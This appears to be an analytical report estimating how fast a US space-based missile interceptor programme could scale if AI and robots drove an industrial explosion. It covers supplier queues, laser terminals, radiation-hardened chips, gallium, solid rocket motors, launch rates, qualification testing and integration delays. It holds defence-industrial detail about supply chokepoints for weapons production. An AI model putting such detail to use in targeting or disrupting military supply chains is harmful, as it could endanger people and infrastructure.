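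The scarcest component would be the reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement at the joint. A typical robot in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Very dexterous hands, which would be useful for working with cables in a satellite factory, would need many more reducers of other kinds. Reducers don't need clean rooms or the precision of computer chips, so Denain and Rivière expect that a rush of demand could raise output 10-fold to 30-fold. They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they don't account for robots that build robots, so their figures could be too low for the later years of an industrial explosion.

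Suppose robots were to replace half of the 480,000 workers in an interceptor programme. If each robot worked at half the human pace but ran around the clock, it would replace about one and a half people, so the programme would need 160,000 robots. That is about three years of the world's robot output at the 2026 rate, but less than six weeks' output at 1.5 million a year. If capable robots arrived at the end of 2027, factories could supply that many well before 2033, when the first interceptors would enter service if the programme moved at Tranche 1's pace. If capable robots arrived in 2032, human technicians would have to build most of the early interceptors.

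## Finding the parts, materials and launches that would run short

A factory with plenty of robots and technicians still stops if one part does not arrive. To find the part most likely to run short, a planner lists everything in an interceptor, asks who makes each item and what those firms buy in turn, and stops at materials that many companies sell. AlixPartners' *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers* does this for GMLRS, a US Army rocket, and gets from the finished weapon down to the oxidizer, aluminium powder and binder in its motor. The scarcest part then sets the rate:

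interceptors per year = lowest value, across all parts, of (yearly supply the programme can get ÷ number in each interceptor)

The Pentagon would struggle to get the numbers needed to predict shortages. *Evidence Baseline Pre-Read* (Quitto-Dickerson, 2026), a briefing from the US Office of Space Commerce, cites a GAO finding that the department relies on more than 200,000 suppliers and knows little about most of those in the lower tiers. AI could piece together scattered purchase records, but some firms treat the identity of their suppliers as a trade secret.

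### Queues and process times

A supplier that quotes two years may have a full order book, or it may make something that takes two years to make. More capacity solves only the first problem. For a new customer:

wait = (orders ahead ÷ orders started per month) + process time

Suppose a firm starts ten sensors a month, has 150 orders waiting and needs four months to make each sensor. A new customer waits 15 months for its turn and four more for the work, or 19 months in all. If the firm doubles its capacity, the total wait falls to 11.5 months. With ten times the capacity, it falls to 5.5 months, but it can't fall below the four months needed to make each sensor.

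A long production process delays the first delivery but doesn't limit yearly output. To finish 325 sensors a month, or 3,900 a year, the firm would only need room for 1,300 in production at once, at different stages.

Binder's growth estimates leave out queues and assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that builders match the fastest demonstrated times. Some physical processes still limit how fast builders can go. Concrete has to harden, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to cure, and a new chip plant needs a period of adjustment before most of its chips work.

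Leaving out queues makes sense when estimating an economy's long-run growth rate, because suppliers that keep expanding can work through their backlogs. But a programme that places orders in 2028 will have to wait in whatever queues exist that year. The government could give those orders priority, but that would delay other customers. New capacity also takes time to build and approve, and Quitto-Dickerson notes that a supplier can have the right equipment but be unable to sell its parts until they qualify.

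If the wait for a product has grown quickly, buyers are probably queuing for it, since manufacturing processes rarely get slower. The clearest case is in *Strengthening America's space supply chain* (2026), a study by the accounting firm PwC and the Aerospace Industries Association. One construction company's records show that in December 2023 no electrical equipment for new sites took more than 52 weeks to arrive, and most took less than 30. Some items now take 130 weeks or more. At least 78 of those weeks must be time in the queue, and PwC attributes much of the shortage to the AI boom.

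The 130-week wait for transformers affects satellite production because many factories take less time than that to build. A new interceptor plant could be finished but have no power. Converting an old car plant avoids much of the problem, since it already has a heavy-duty electricity supply. An industrial explosion might at first make the wait longer, because robot factories and data centres need the same transformers.

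Industry-wide averages don't show such waits. PwC puts unfilled orders for American electrical equipment and appliances at $51 billion in 2024, against yearly shipments of $201 billion, which is only about three months of work for the industry as a whole.

### The industry's account of its shortages

PwC and the association interviewed government agencies, large contractors and suppliers for their study. Breaking Defense's *Capacity gap for 9 specialized components gnarls space supply chain* (2026) reports the main finding as a serious lack of capacity for nine specialised components, including rocket nozzles, actuators and laser links. Some critical components have three or fewer qualified American suppliers. A less obvious shortage is in metal finishing, where companies found only two or three shops able to apply certain finishes, and backlogs made waits up to four times as long as normal.

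Yet the wider aerospace industry was using only 74 percent of its capacity in December 2025. A planner looking only at that figure would conclude that there was room to grow.

The association behind the study represents companies that would benefit from the public money it recommends, and PwC sells advice on supply chains, so both have an interest in its conclusions. PwC also reports that companies it has worked with cut lead times from over a year to less than 100 days by reorganising their supply chains. This claim promotes PwC's services, but it also supports Binder's approach, because the companies could hardly have saved so much time if most of the wait had been physical work.

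In July 2026 PwC and the association published a survey of executives in defence, aviation and space. According to Quitto-Dickerson, 85 percent said they could support a 25 percent rise in production within 18 months, but between 33 and 42 percent said they could not or would not triple or quadruple production on any timeline. Aerospace America's *Technical Realities, Industrial-Base Bottlenecks, and the Role of AIAA* estimates that Golden Dome's suppliers need five to six times their present capacity.

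Suppliers' unwillingness to expand may matter more than their inability to. US government contract awards for space products rose 56 percent between fiscal 2020 and 2021, then fell 49 percent between 2022 and 2024. A supplier that had doubled its factory at the peak would have regretted it. In Breaking Defense's *The space supply chain is getting stretched* (2026), Chuck Beames, who chairs a small-satellite industry group, says that supply is "not really an issue" and that investors are waiting for the government to order satellites. Todd Harrison, whose interceptor numbers appeared earlier, also thinks suppliers doubt that the Pentagon's plans will be funded.

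If they are right, firm orders would shorten many of these queues without AI. Robots might help too, by making it less risky to build early. A plant full of general-purpose robots could switch to another product if the Pentagon changed its plans, whereas a specialised production line might stand idle.

### Laser terminals and encryption devices

A laser terminal is a small telescope with a laser and a pointing mechanism. It lets satellites exchange far more data than they could by radio, with less interference. According to Space Ambition's *Optical Satellite Communication*, its optics have to stay parallel to within a few microradians through the shaking of launch and years of temperature changes. A five-microradian error would move the beam by five metres at 1,000 kilometres. Many companies that can build one good terminal struggle to achieve this alignment in series production.

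The Space Development Agency has qualified four terminal suppliers. Rocket Lab bought one of them, Mynaric, to relieve a shortage of affordable terminals, according to GovCon Wire. Tesat, a German subsidiary of Airbus, opened a plant in August 2024 that can make about 100 terminals a month. A few years earlier, it made one a year. The American supplier CACI delivered about 15 in the year to August 2024 and expected to deliver 100 in the next, according to Space Intel Report. For one launch, CACI supplied 21 terminals and Tesat 42, according to The Journal of Space Commerce.

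If each interceptor carried two terminals, 3,900 interceptors a year would need 7,800 terminals, the full capacity of six or seven plants like Tesat's. That would be a big expansion, but Tesat's own growth suggests that the wait is mostly due to a backlog of orders.

The shortage of optical terminals has been slow to ease. Machi, in *Laser-Link Communications Industry Hits Stride Ahead Of SDA Launches*, found signs of a more mature industry shortly before the Space Development Agency's September 2025 launch, but in 2026 ISS Tracker's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagon's proliferated constellation* still described a shortage. Some accounts exaggerate the resulting delays. PwC, citing GAO, says the agency's demonstration satellites launched two years late, but GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025) gives 2022 as the planned date for the first launch, which took place in 2023.

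Interceptors might also work without laser terminals. An interceptor needs to receive little more than a target's path and an order to fire, and a relay satellite could send both by radio. Radio is easier to jam, so the designers would have to decide whether saving thousands of terminals was worth the risk.

Encryption devices scramble commands and data so that an enemy cannot read them or take control of the satellite. They are specialised electronics, and the National Security Agency has to approve any design that protects classified traffic. They helped to delay Tranche 1, but Air & Space Forces Magazine does not give waiting times for them.

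Extra factories would not shorten the time it takes to approve a new design. But the agency has to approve each design only once, and the government could then have several trusted electronics plants make the same device. A programme that chose an existing device would skip most of the approval work and mainly wait in the queue.

### Radiation-hardened chips

Radiation in orbit can flip bits in a computer's memory and gradually damage its circuits. Manufacturers make chips more resistant by changing the circuit layout or materials, then test samples under radiation. Lieutenant General Philip Garrant, who heads the Space Force's buying command, has called these radiation-resistant chips the greatest supply risk for US space systems, according to The Space Review's *Strategy is easy, but logistics is hard. Golden Dome proves it*. But when he gave examples of supply problems in February 2026,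 he named laser links, fuel tanks and software.

Prices give some idea of which parts are hard to supply. PwC found that a development kit for a radiation-tolerant programmable chip cost about $23,800, compared with $230 for an ordinary commercial kit. Some of the difference pays for better materials, but much of it pays for testing and paperwork, whose cost the manufacturer has to spread over few sales.

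Interceptors would need very few chips by the industry's standards. If each used 20 hardened chips, 3,900 interceptors would need 78,000 a year. A silicon wafer holds about 270 chips one centimetre across, so even if half of them failed, fewer than 600 wafers would be enough. A large commercial plant starts processing more wafers than that in a day. A state could probably meet this demand by giving interceptors priority on existing approved lines.

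Building a new line would take much longer because of the adjustment period on Binder's list. A wafer takes about three months to go through hundreds of steps, and engineers discover many of the faults only at the end. If a plant needed four consecutive rounds of corrections, they would take a year even if AI diagnosed every fault immediately. Engineers can overlap some rounds and test wafers partway through, so AI could save part of that year.

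Ordinary commercial chips could replace some radiation-hardened ones. Metal shielding stops much of the radiation in low orbit, and three processors can run the same calculation so that two correct results override one error. The most energetic particles still get through the shielding. An enemy could also add radiation by exploding a nuclear weapon in space, which is one reason military satellites use hardened parts. An interceptor has only a couple of minutes to reach its target, so a computer restart at the wrong moment would make it miss. PwC adds that commercial manufacturers revise their products often, and each revision can force a satellite maker to certify the part again.

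A state could instead build more satellites and accept that they will fail sooner. If cheaper chips halved an interceptor's life to two and a half years, keeping 7,800 in orbit would take 3,120 replacements a year instead of 1,560. The state would also need twice as many sensors, motors and launches. This trade makes sense only if hardened chips are much scarcer than everything else in the interceptor.

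### Infrared sensors and critical minerals

Manufacturers make the infrared arrays that detect a missile's heat by growing thin crystal layers that absorb infrared light, dividing them into thousands of tiny detectors and bonding them to a chip that reads the signals. Small flaws in the crystal can ruin an array. As in chipmaking, a new production line therefore needs time to raise the share of arrays that work, and buying more furnaces does not remove that delay.

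*Golden Dome's Hidden Chokepoints* (Turner, 2026) lists infrared sensors among the five groups of components most likely to hold up the missile shield. PwC's table of bottlenecks does not include them, so the evidence of a shortage is weaker than for laser links. Boeing opened a new sensor line in California in February 2026, partly to supply 12 missile-tracking satellites due in 2027. An interceptor could use a smaller sensor than a tracking satellite, because it looks at one target at closer range. But production would have to grow from supplying dozens of satellites to supplying thousands of interceptors, and estimates for sensors deserve a wider margin of error than those for laser-link terminals.

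Infrared lenses often contain germanium, and efficient solar cells use both germanium and gallium arsenide. Both supply chains depend heavily on China. Quitto-Dickerson cites an estimate that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. China's exports of raw gallium fell 94 percent in 2025, and shipments to the United States almost stopped. Gallium prices outside China more than tripled from the start of that year.

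Unlike a queue, an export ban can't be ended by paying the usual supplier more. But the amounts needed are small. Even if each interceptor used a kilogram of gallium, 3,900 interceptors a year would need only about four tonnes, and tripling the price of a kilogram would add little to the cost of a satellite. A government that started early could recycle scrap, build a refinery or fill a stockpile. Designers could also use silicon solar cells, which need larger panels for the same power, and replace some germanium lenses with mirrors.

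Rare earth metals present a similar problem for missile guidance systems. According to Aerospace America, nearly all of the world's refining capacity is in China. A new refinery elsewhere would take time to build and then to adjust, so a state that started building one only after the embargo would probably face a delay of a year or more.

### Solid rocket motors

An interceptor needs a strong push within seconds of the order to fire. Solid rocket motors suit this well because they can sit ready for years and need no pumps. L3Harris' *Solid Rocket Motor Propulsion* (2020) describes the propellant as a mixture of fuel, oxidizer and binder baked until it is about as firm as a pencil eraser. Workers pour the mixture into a case before it cures, then fit a nozzle and an igniter.

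Northrop Grumman and L3Harris make most American solid rocket motors, and they share many suppliers. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) examines these shared suppliers in detail.

| Input | American supply | Current obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium perchlorate, the oxidizer | One maker, which is investing $100 million in expansion | Propellants and explosive parts can take a year to obtain |
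| HTPB-45M, a binder | A small company wants to become the second supplier | 18 to 24 months to start and qualify production once funding arrives |
| Nozzles | Three main makers of the carbonised rayon fabric used in them | 7 to 10 months for some types |
| Cases | Several makers, with steel cases especially hard to get | Tooling and suitable materials |

More equipment has already shortened some of these queues. After L3Harris paid for new tooling at a case supplier, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. A similar investment raised a nozzle supplier's capacity by 350 percent. L3Harris chose these examples and did not say how small the original output was, but they suggest that a few machines can increase output substantially.

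Other delays come from slow physical processes. Carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material used in some nozzles, has to be soaked and baked repeatedly, which can take months. Propellant also has to cure slowly, because heating it too much can leave stresses that crack it later. If curing took two weeks, a factory making 3,900 motors a year would need enough ovens and moulds for 150 motors at a time, but curing would delay the first delivery by only two weeks.

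Changing suppliers can add a longer delay. Andy Davis of the motor maker Nammo told Breaking Defense that a propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients. A new brand of aluminium powder can change how the mixture burns, so the company may have to requalify the propellant, then the motor and possibly the whole missile. A second supplier shortens the queue only after that work is done. A programme that qualified both suppliers' ingredients from the start would avoid having to requalify in the middle of production.

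Explosives are also dangerous to make in a hurry. In October 2025 an explosion at a Tennessee plant that supplied the rocket motor industry killed 16 people and levelled a building. Robots would keep people out of danger, but an accident would still destroy equipment and interrupt supplies, so factories would have to keep their buildings far apart.

The companies disagree about what the industry lacks. L3Harris's chief executive argued that a third motor maker would only end up waiting behind the other two for the same suppliers. Northrop says in ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production* that there is substantial room to expand if the government offers longer contracts. Rumbaugh and Karako, in *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, see new suppliers and direct investment in them as part of the answer. Two new motor makers, Ursa Major and X-Bow,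 helped fund the report. Each position suits the companies behind it, but all three are consistent with a supplier backlog that money could reduce.

Northrop plans to raise output from 13,000 rocket motors a year to more than 25,000 by 2029, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Northrop Grumman нарастит выпуск ракетных двигателей в США вдвое к 2029 году*. In September 2026, Avio USA began building a Virginia plant to make thousands of smaller motors a year. Hoffmann (2026), in *Slow Burn*, cautions that such newcomers diversify supply only if their motors qualify and their ingredients come from different places. Northrop's doubling will take about three years, despite strong demand and more than $1 billion of investment. In an economy that doubled every year, total output would rise eightfold in that time.

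The amount of propellant should be manageable. If each interceptor carried half a tonne, building 3,900 a year would take 1,950 tonnes. The space shuttle's two boosters burned about 1,000 tonnes per flight, and the shuttle flew several times in most years. An industry expert told Breaking Defense (2026) that the shuttle's retirement reduced demand and that many plants still have more capacity than they use. However, those plants made a few very large motors, and an interceptor programme would need thousands of small ones.

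Liquid-fuel engines could replace some solid motors, but they need valves that work in a vacuum and survive launch. PwC's interviewees often found three or fewer companies willing to quote a price for such valves. Switching to liquid fuel could easily replace a shortage of solid motors with a shortage of valves.

### Launching 3,900 interceptors a year

The number of flights depends on weight:

flights = (number of satellites × mass of each) ÷ payload per flight

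If each interceptor weighs one tonne, launching 3,900 of them would take about 230 Falcon 9 flights a year, because the rocket can carry about 17 tonnes to a low orbit when SpaceX recovers the booster. The number of flights could be higher if the interceptors filled the space under the nose cone before reaching the weight limit. It would be 186 a year if each rocket carried 21 interceptors, which is how many satellites the Space Development Agency has fitted on one rocket.

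Falcon 9 flew about 165 times in 2025, mostly to launch Starlink satellites. The interceptors would need more flights than that, and over half as many as the entire industry would make at one launch a day. PwC (2026) expected the industry to average more than one a day in 2026. There would be slightly more interceptors than the 3,708 objects that PwC counts as launched in the United States in 2025. Launch capacity would have to roughly double if Starlink kept its rockets, whereas military satellite production would have to rise 50-fold.

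Falcon 9 reuses its booster but needs a new upper stage for every flight, so 230 extra flights would need 230 extra upper stages. Pads would be less of a problem, because two pads that each launched once every three days could handle about 240 flights a year. Permits could be a tighter limit. In 2025 the Air Force raised SpaceX's yearly limit at Vandenberg, the California base where the agency launches its satellites, from 50 launches to 100. A government at war could lift the cap, but the base would still need more power and transport links, which Quitto-Dickerson lists among the requirements for a faster pace.

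SpaceX designed its much larger Starship to carry 100 tonnes or more. At 100 tonnes, 39 flights a year would be enough. In 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration allowed up to 25 flights a year from the Texas site, so SpaceX would also have to use its new pads in Florida. Starship has a much shorter record than Falcon 9, so a forecaster should rely on the cargo it has delivered.

Larger rockets also create a new delay. Interceptors have to be spread over many orbital planes to cover the Earth, and one launch normally reaches only one plane. Operators can move satellites to neighbouring planes by leaving them at different heights, where their orbital planes rotate around the Earth at different rates, but this takes weeks or months. A Starship carrying 100 interceptors might therefore put them in space sooner than a series of Falcon 9s would, but some might reach their planned orbits later.

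Preparing satellites for flight also became a major bottleneck during the agency's first operational launches, so the agency took over the planning from its contractors. A Falcon 9 fault briefly stopped flights in early February 2026. At 3,900 interceptors a year, a one-month grounding would delay the launch of about 325.

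## Estimating the time needed for testing and integration

An interceptor that reaches orbit on schedule may still not work, and nobody can repair it there. Engineers therefore look for its faults on the ground by shaking, heating, cooling and irradiating it. They also have to make it work with other satellites and with the control centre that would order it to fire. AI could shorten this stage, because satellites spend fairly little of it in test chambers. Most of the delay comes from correcting faults and from learning things that only a flight can show.

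### What the tests look for

The main American military standard is the U.S. Air Force's *Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage and Space Vehicles* (2014), or SMC-S-016. *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016* (Welch, 2026) explains that the Space Force now uses the same text under the name SSC-S-016. Welch works for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the Space Force. NASA has a similar document, the General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS).

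A rocket's engines shake a satellite hard enough to crack solder and loosen connectors, so technicians reproduce the shaking by bolting the satellite to a vibrating table and exposing it to very loud noise. They also fire the devices that will release it from the rocket, which send a sharp shock through the structure. In orbit, the satellite moves in and out of sunlight with no air to carry heat away, so technicians heat and cool it in a vacuum chamber.

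| Test | Qualification, once per design | Acceptance, on each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Random vibration (GEVS) | 2 minutes in each direction, at twice the expected power | 1 minute in each direction, at the expected level |
| Noise (GEVS) | 2 minutes, at twice the expected power | 1 minute, at the expected level |
| Release shock (GEVS) | 2 firings | 1 firing |
| Temperature cycles for an electronic unit (SMC-S-016) | 27 cycles, from −34°C to 71°C | 14 cycles, from −24°C to 61°C |
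| Vacuum cycles for a whole satellite (SMC-S-016) | 8 cycles, 10°C beyond the predicted extremes | 4 cycles, at the predicted extremes |

Acceptance also includes a burn-in, in which each electronic unit spends at least 200 hours in temperature cycles or running hot, so that weak parts fail before launch. A revision due in 2026 cuts this to between 150 and 175 hours. According to Welch, temperature tests find 58 percent of the failures in tests of single units and 70 percent in tests of complete satellites.

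Other tests check for electromagnetic interference. A radio transmitter might disturb a sensor or, on an interceptor, set off the motor's igniter. Engineers do radiation tests on sample chips because the tests damage them. They use a gamma-ray source to measure how a chip degrades as the dose builds up, and a particle beam to measure how often single particles upset it. Life tests put batteries and moving parts through as much use as they will get in orbit.

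### Days in the chamber, months on the schedule

By the standard's figures, the temperature cycles needed for qualification take only about 113 hours, or just under five days. The unit goes through 23 cycles in air and four more in vacuum. The temperature changes by 3 to 5°C a minute in air and more slowly in vacuum, and the unit stays at each extreme for one hour, or four hours on the first and last cycles. Pumping out the air usually takes less than a day.

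Qualification still takes months, largely because tests reveal faults that must be fixed. Suppose the tests on a new interceptor take eight weeks and reveal three faults. Each fault takes two weeks to diagnose, two to design a correction, one to make the new part and one to repeat the test, so the total is 26 weeks. If AI cut diagnosis and redesign from four weeks to half a week per fault, the total would fall to 15.5 weeks. Further savings would have to come from making parts faster or having fewer faults.

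A fault in one component can affect several contractors. In 2023, after the Space Development Agency's Tranche 1 contractors had completed their critical design reviews, the agency learned that a component several of them used needed a redesign and new qualification tests. GAO found that two contractors changed suppliers and one had to hold another design review almost a year after its first.

More test chambers would speed up qualification only a little. Vibration can start a crack that shows up only when the part heats and cools, so Welch recommends doing the vibration test first. Testing several copies at once gives more evidence, but each copy still has to go through the tests in order. Engineers also test individual units before they assemble a satellite, because correcting a fault in a finished satellite takes about ten times as much money and time as correcting it in a unit.

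Adding chambers does speed up acceptance testing. If each interceptor contained 20 electronic units and each unit needed 200 hours of testing, a programme making 3,900 interceptors a year would have about 1,800 units under test at any time. Chambers that work in air are ordinary commercial products, but vacuum chambers are often custom designs, so a programme should order them early. If each finished interceptor spent a week in a vacuum chamber, the programme would need about 75 of them, or fewer if several interceptors fitted in each.

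### Why mass production does not remove acceptance tests

Evidence from military satellites suggests that a factory making thousands of identical interceptors would still need to test each one. In vacuum tests of 40 satellites between 2001 and 2017, engineers found 130 faults serious enough to harm the mission or its reliability, or 3.3 per satellite. Satellites built later in a series had no fewer faults than the early ones. At the same rate, 3,900 interceptors a year would have almost 13,000 serious faults.

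Those satellites were probably more complicated than an interceptor, and people built them in small numbers. Robots might make fewer mistakes. But the most common cause was a failed component, so component suppliers would have to improve too.

Running fewer temperature cycles would save some time. Half of the failures appear in the first cycle. Welch presents data on more than 2,500 units in which eight cycles reveal about 85 percent of failures and 14 reveal about 95 percent. Each further cycle reveals fewer, so stopping at eight is reasonable for a satellite whose loss would not matter much.

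A good production record can also shorten testing. Welch and McCarthy (2020), in *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles*, reduce acceptance testing from 14 cycles to 10 for electronic units with a good record. The new units must come from the same facility as the proven ones, with identical tools and processes, the same level of staff training and no harmful gaps in production. These conditions would be hard to meet during an industrial explosion, because a state that opened a new factory every few months, or replaced its technicians with robots, would have to build up a record again each time.

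The two engineers allow no such reduction for qualification, because a programme repeats qualification only when the design or process has changed. But NASA lets a project skip it for hardware that closely resembles a qualified design and will face no harsher conditions. This exemption helps with a standard radio or battery, but not with the first interceptor of its kind.

### How many successes are enough

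The tests so far show whether an interceptor survives launch and orbit. Whether it can hit a missile is a separate question, and answering it takes repeated trials. Suppose each interceptor of a design succeeds with probability *R*. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. To be confident at level *C* that the design is at least that reliable, a tester needs enough successes that a worse design would have produced them with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. With no failures, the number of trials is:

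n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

| Reliability to show | Trials without a failure, for 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 63 percent | 5 |
| 80 percent | 11 |
| 90 percent | 22 |
| 95 percent | 45 |
| 99 percent | 230 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate 90 percent reliability from 22 to 38. A design that is exactly 90 percent reliable would get through 22 trials without a failure only about one time in ten, while a 97 percent reliable design would do so about half the time. A programme aiming to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a design considerably more reliable than the standard requires.

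The trials also have to resemble real use. Firing 22 interceptors at one slow target on a clear day would provide little evidence of how well they would stop a volley of missiles with decoys. If engineers change the guidance software after the fifteenth trial, they cannot automatically count the first 15 trials as tests of the new version. Rapid redesign, one of AI's main advantages, therefore makes older test results less useful.

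An industrial explosion could help with ground trials. Suppose an interceptor works only if its sensor, guidance and motor all work, and they fail independently. The reliability of the whole is then the product of the three reliabilities, so the chance that each part passes 22 trials equals the chance that 22 complete interceptors succeed. A state with cheap motors and enough test stands could fire 22 motors in a day. Testing the parts separately would still miss faults that arise between them, such as motor vibration that blurs the sensor's image.

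### Five years of ageing in a few weeks

Interceptors have to work after as long as five years in orbit, and no programme in a hurry can wait that long to find out whether they do. Engineers speed up ageing with heat, because many of the chemical changes that ruin electronics happen faster in hot parts. The Arrhenius formula gives the speedup:

speedup = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T in use − 1 ÷ T in test)]

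*E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a process depends on temperature. Boltzmann's constant, *k*, is 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a circuit will run at 25°C (298 K), engineers test it at 85°C (358 K), and *E* is 0.7 electronvolts. The speedup is then 96, so 19 days in the oven are equivalent to five years in orbit.

The result depends heavily on *E*, which engineers have to measure for each kind of failure. If *E* is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the speedup is only 26 and the test has to last 70 days. A team that wrongly assumed 0.7 and stopped after 19 days would have simulated only about 16 months of use.

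Heat also does nothing to reveal some failures. It cannot reproduce radiation damage or a lubricant that evaporates in vacuum. Nor does steady heat cause fatigue, the slow cracking of joints that expand and contract. A satellite that circles the Earth every 90 minutes passes through sunlight and shadow about 29,000 times in five years. Engineers can replace many small temperature swings with fewer large ones, using a rule that Welch gives for screening tests:

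number of cycles × (temperature range)^1.4 = constant

If the electronics warmed and cooled by 10°C on each orbit, five years in orbit would equal about 1,100 test cycles over a range of 105°C. At three hours a cycle, the test would take four and a half months. The rule is meant for finding faulty units, so it gives only a rough idea of lifetime. But the estimate suggests that physical ageing tests can take months even if AI does all the analysis instantly.

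These tests need not delay the first launch. A state can put interceptors in orbit while copies on the ground continue to age, if it accepts the risk of having to replace the orbiting ones early. If the interceptors lasted three years instead of five, the state would need two-thirds more replacements each year.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation already speeds up design, but it is less clear how many physical tests it could replace.

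Thermal models are a good example because engineers have long compared their predictions with temperatures in orbit. Over three decades of flight data, engineers have needed a margin of about 11°C either way to cover 95 percent of actual temperatures. The margin has not shrunk, even though computers are vastly faster. Part of the reason may be that newer satellites pack more power into the same area. Welch also notes that the basic methods have not changed. AI might find better methods, especially if companies pooled their flight data, but nobody has flight data for a new interceptor.

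Engineers calibrate the thermal model with a thermal balance test. They put the first satellite in a vacuum chamber and let its temperatures settle in at least three conditions: running hot, running cold and switched off in the cold. They then adjust the model until it matches the measured temperatures. This usually happens during the first cycle of a vacuum test that the satellite needs anyway, so removing the balance test would save little time.

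NASA allows engineers to qualify some structures by analysis alone, but only with a larger safety margin. An ordinary metal structure has to withstand 1.4 times its maximum expected steady load without breaking, or 2.6 times if it isn't physically tested. The larger margin adds weight, which could be acceptable for a bracket but would reduce a whole interceptor's speed and therefore its reach. NASA does not let engineers qualify composite structures by analysis alone.

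Simulation is less useful for acceptance testing because it models the design and can't reveal a badly soldered joint in a particular copy. AI could compare X-ray images and electrical readings from thousands of copies to find unusual ones, which might justify a shorter test for the rest. The factory would first have to show that this method finds the same faults as heating and cooling each copy.

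### Flight tests of an interceptor

Few satellites are similar to interceptors, which may sit almost idle for years and then heat up, accelerate and finish their work within minutes. Welch notes that the standard temperature tests may need changes for interceptors because their hardware does not settle at a steady temperature.

On the ground, engineers can connect the real sensor and flight computer to a system that simulates an approaching missile. This lets them run thousands of attacks, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage. But the simulator's accuracy is limited by what its programmers know about the missile's exhaust, the background behind it and the interceptor's own vibration. Flight tests add to that knowledge and expose errors in the simulator. Even the first few flights are therefore valuable, because each one improves all the simulated attacks that follow.

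Test flights take time because they require target missiles, a clear test range and analysis of the results. Completing 22 flights would take nearly two years at one a month, or five months at one a week. AI could analyse the results overnight, and automated factories could make plenty of targets, so a weekly pace seems possible in an industrial explosion. The Space Force's first demonstrations, planned for 2027, will come too early to benefit much.

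If a flight failed, the weekly schedule would probably stop. Engineers would have to find the cause, change the next interceptor, and perhaps restart the count of test flights. A planner should therefore allow closer to a year than five months, even if industry is very fast.

### Making the parts of a network work together

Integration caused much of the Space Development Agency's trouble, and GAO's January 2026 review shows how that trouble started with claims about how ready the technology was. US agencies rate a technology's readiness from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system that has worked on a real mission). At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those of its mission. The agency rated its tracking satellites at 6 before Tranche 1 began and at 7 before Tranche 2. GAO found these ratings inaccurate. Three of the contractors had never shown such satellites working in low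 orbit when their tranche began.

In July 2024 the agency gave Tranche 2 a higher maturity rating than Tranche 1, though Tranche 2's design was less advanced. It relied on informal assessments from contractors and gave each satellite a single rating, which could hide an immature sensor or piece of software. AI could check every component's rating against its test records in a day, but the agency would have to choose to do this. GAO still lists its recommendation for a more detailed assessment as open.

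A more practical problem was connecting the ground systems. Each of the five Tranche 1 satellite contracts includes its own control system, which has to connect to a central one from General Dynamics. The companies all worked from the same top-level description but filled in the details differently. General Dynamics compared the result to railway tracks that do not meet. The agency awarded the ground contract three months after the satellite contracts for Tranche 1, and 11 months after them for Tranche 2.

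To sort out such problems, the ground contractor was holding 22 working groups a week. AI should be very good at this kind of work. It could read every specification, find the mismatches and write software to bridge them before anyone built the hardware. But rivals do not like to show each other their designs. One supplier could not fully share useful lessons from Tranche 0 with its Tranche 1 customer because its earlier contract did not allow it. For Tranche 3, the agency has hired a separate company to handle integration for $55 million.

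Ground testing was unfinished when the first Tranche 1 satellites launched in September 2025. The agency accepted that it might find some faults in orbit, where they are harder to fix.

Laser links were another risk. The agency had planned to demonstrate eight laser capabilities with Tranche 0. By December 2024, one of its four contractors had demonstrated three of them, another had demonstrated one, and the other two had demonstrated none, according to GAO's 2025 report. By then, the agency had awarded almost $10 billion in contracts for the next two tranches. When satellites from different makers formed a link, both used terminals from Tesat, so this was weak evidence that terminals from different suppliers would work together.

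A laser beam is about 1,000 times narrower than a radio beam, so even slight vibration can make it miss. Satellites in different orbital planes pass each other and separate, so they have to quickly find another satellite to link to each time. Engineers can test the laser terminals on the ground, and AI can improve the pointing software. But engineers can't be certain until after launch how much a particular satellite shakes in orbit or whether the software can correct for it.

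The sensor software arrived even later. To keep to the Tranche 0 launch date, one contractor launched its satellites without their onboard image-processing software. The agency loaded it onto the first satellite in March 2025, when the satellite had been in orbit for nearly two years. By then the contractor had received materials for later tranches, so it was too late to use what it learned in their design. If AI had written the software in time for launch, the programme would have gained nearly two more years of experience with it.

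Even good software would have needed real images from orbit. Tranche 0 sensors recorded for ten minutes when an operator commanded them to, and with only two ground stations, downloading the data took several days. Tranche 1 has to detect launches automatically and report them almost immediately. Pentagon officials told GAO that picking out a target against heavy background clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking system. Each new sensor has to be tested in orbit because each images the Earth differently.

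### Checks after launch

Operators switch on a new satellite step by step. They check its power and temperatures, test its radios and aim its sensors at known objects to calibrate them. The Space Development Agency planned four to six months for this, but its first two Tranche 1 batches took longer. The third batch, launched after engineers had fixed the known faults, moved faster.

AI could speed up such learning by reading every satellite's data continuously and suggesting corrections within minutes. But some steps involve waiting, because new satellites may have to climb to their final orbit, release trapped gases before their most sensitive equipment can run, or pass over a suitable target. If waiting took two months of a five-month checkout and AI made the other three months of work ten times faster, the checkout would take about ten weeks.

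The delays described above differ in how much AI could do about them.

| Cause of delay | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Ground systems that do not connect | Finding mismatches and writing code | Access to rivals' designs, trials with real equipment |
| Sensor software missing at launch | Most of the programming | Checking it against real images |
| Overstated readiness | Comparing claims with test records | Demonstrating immature parts |
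| A faulty component | Diagnosis and redesign | Making and requalifying the new part |
| Unproven laser links | Pointing software | Trials between moving satellites |
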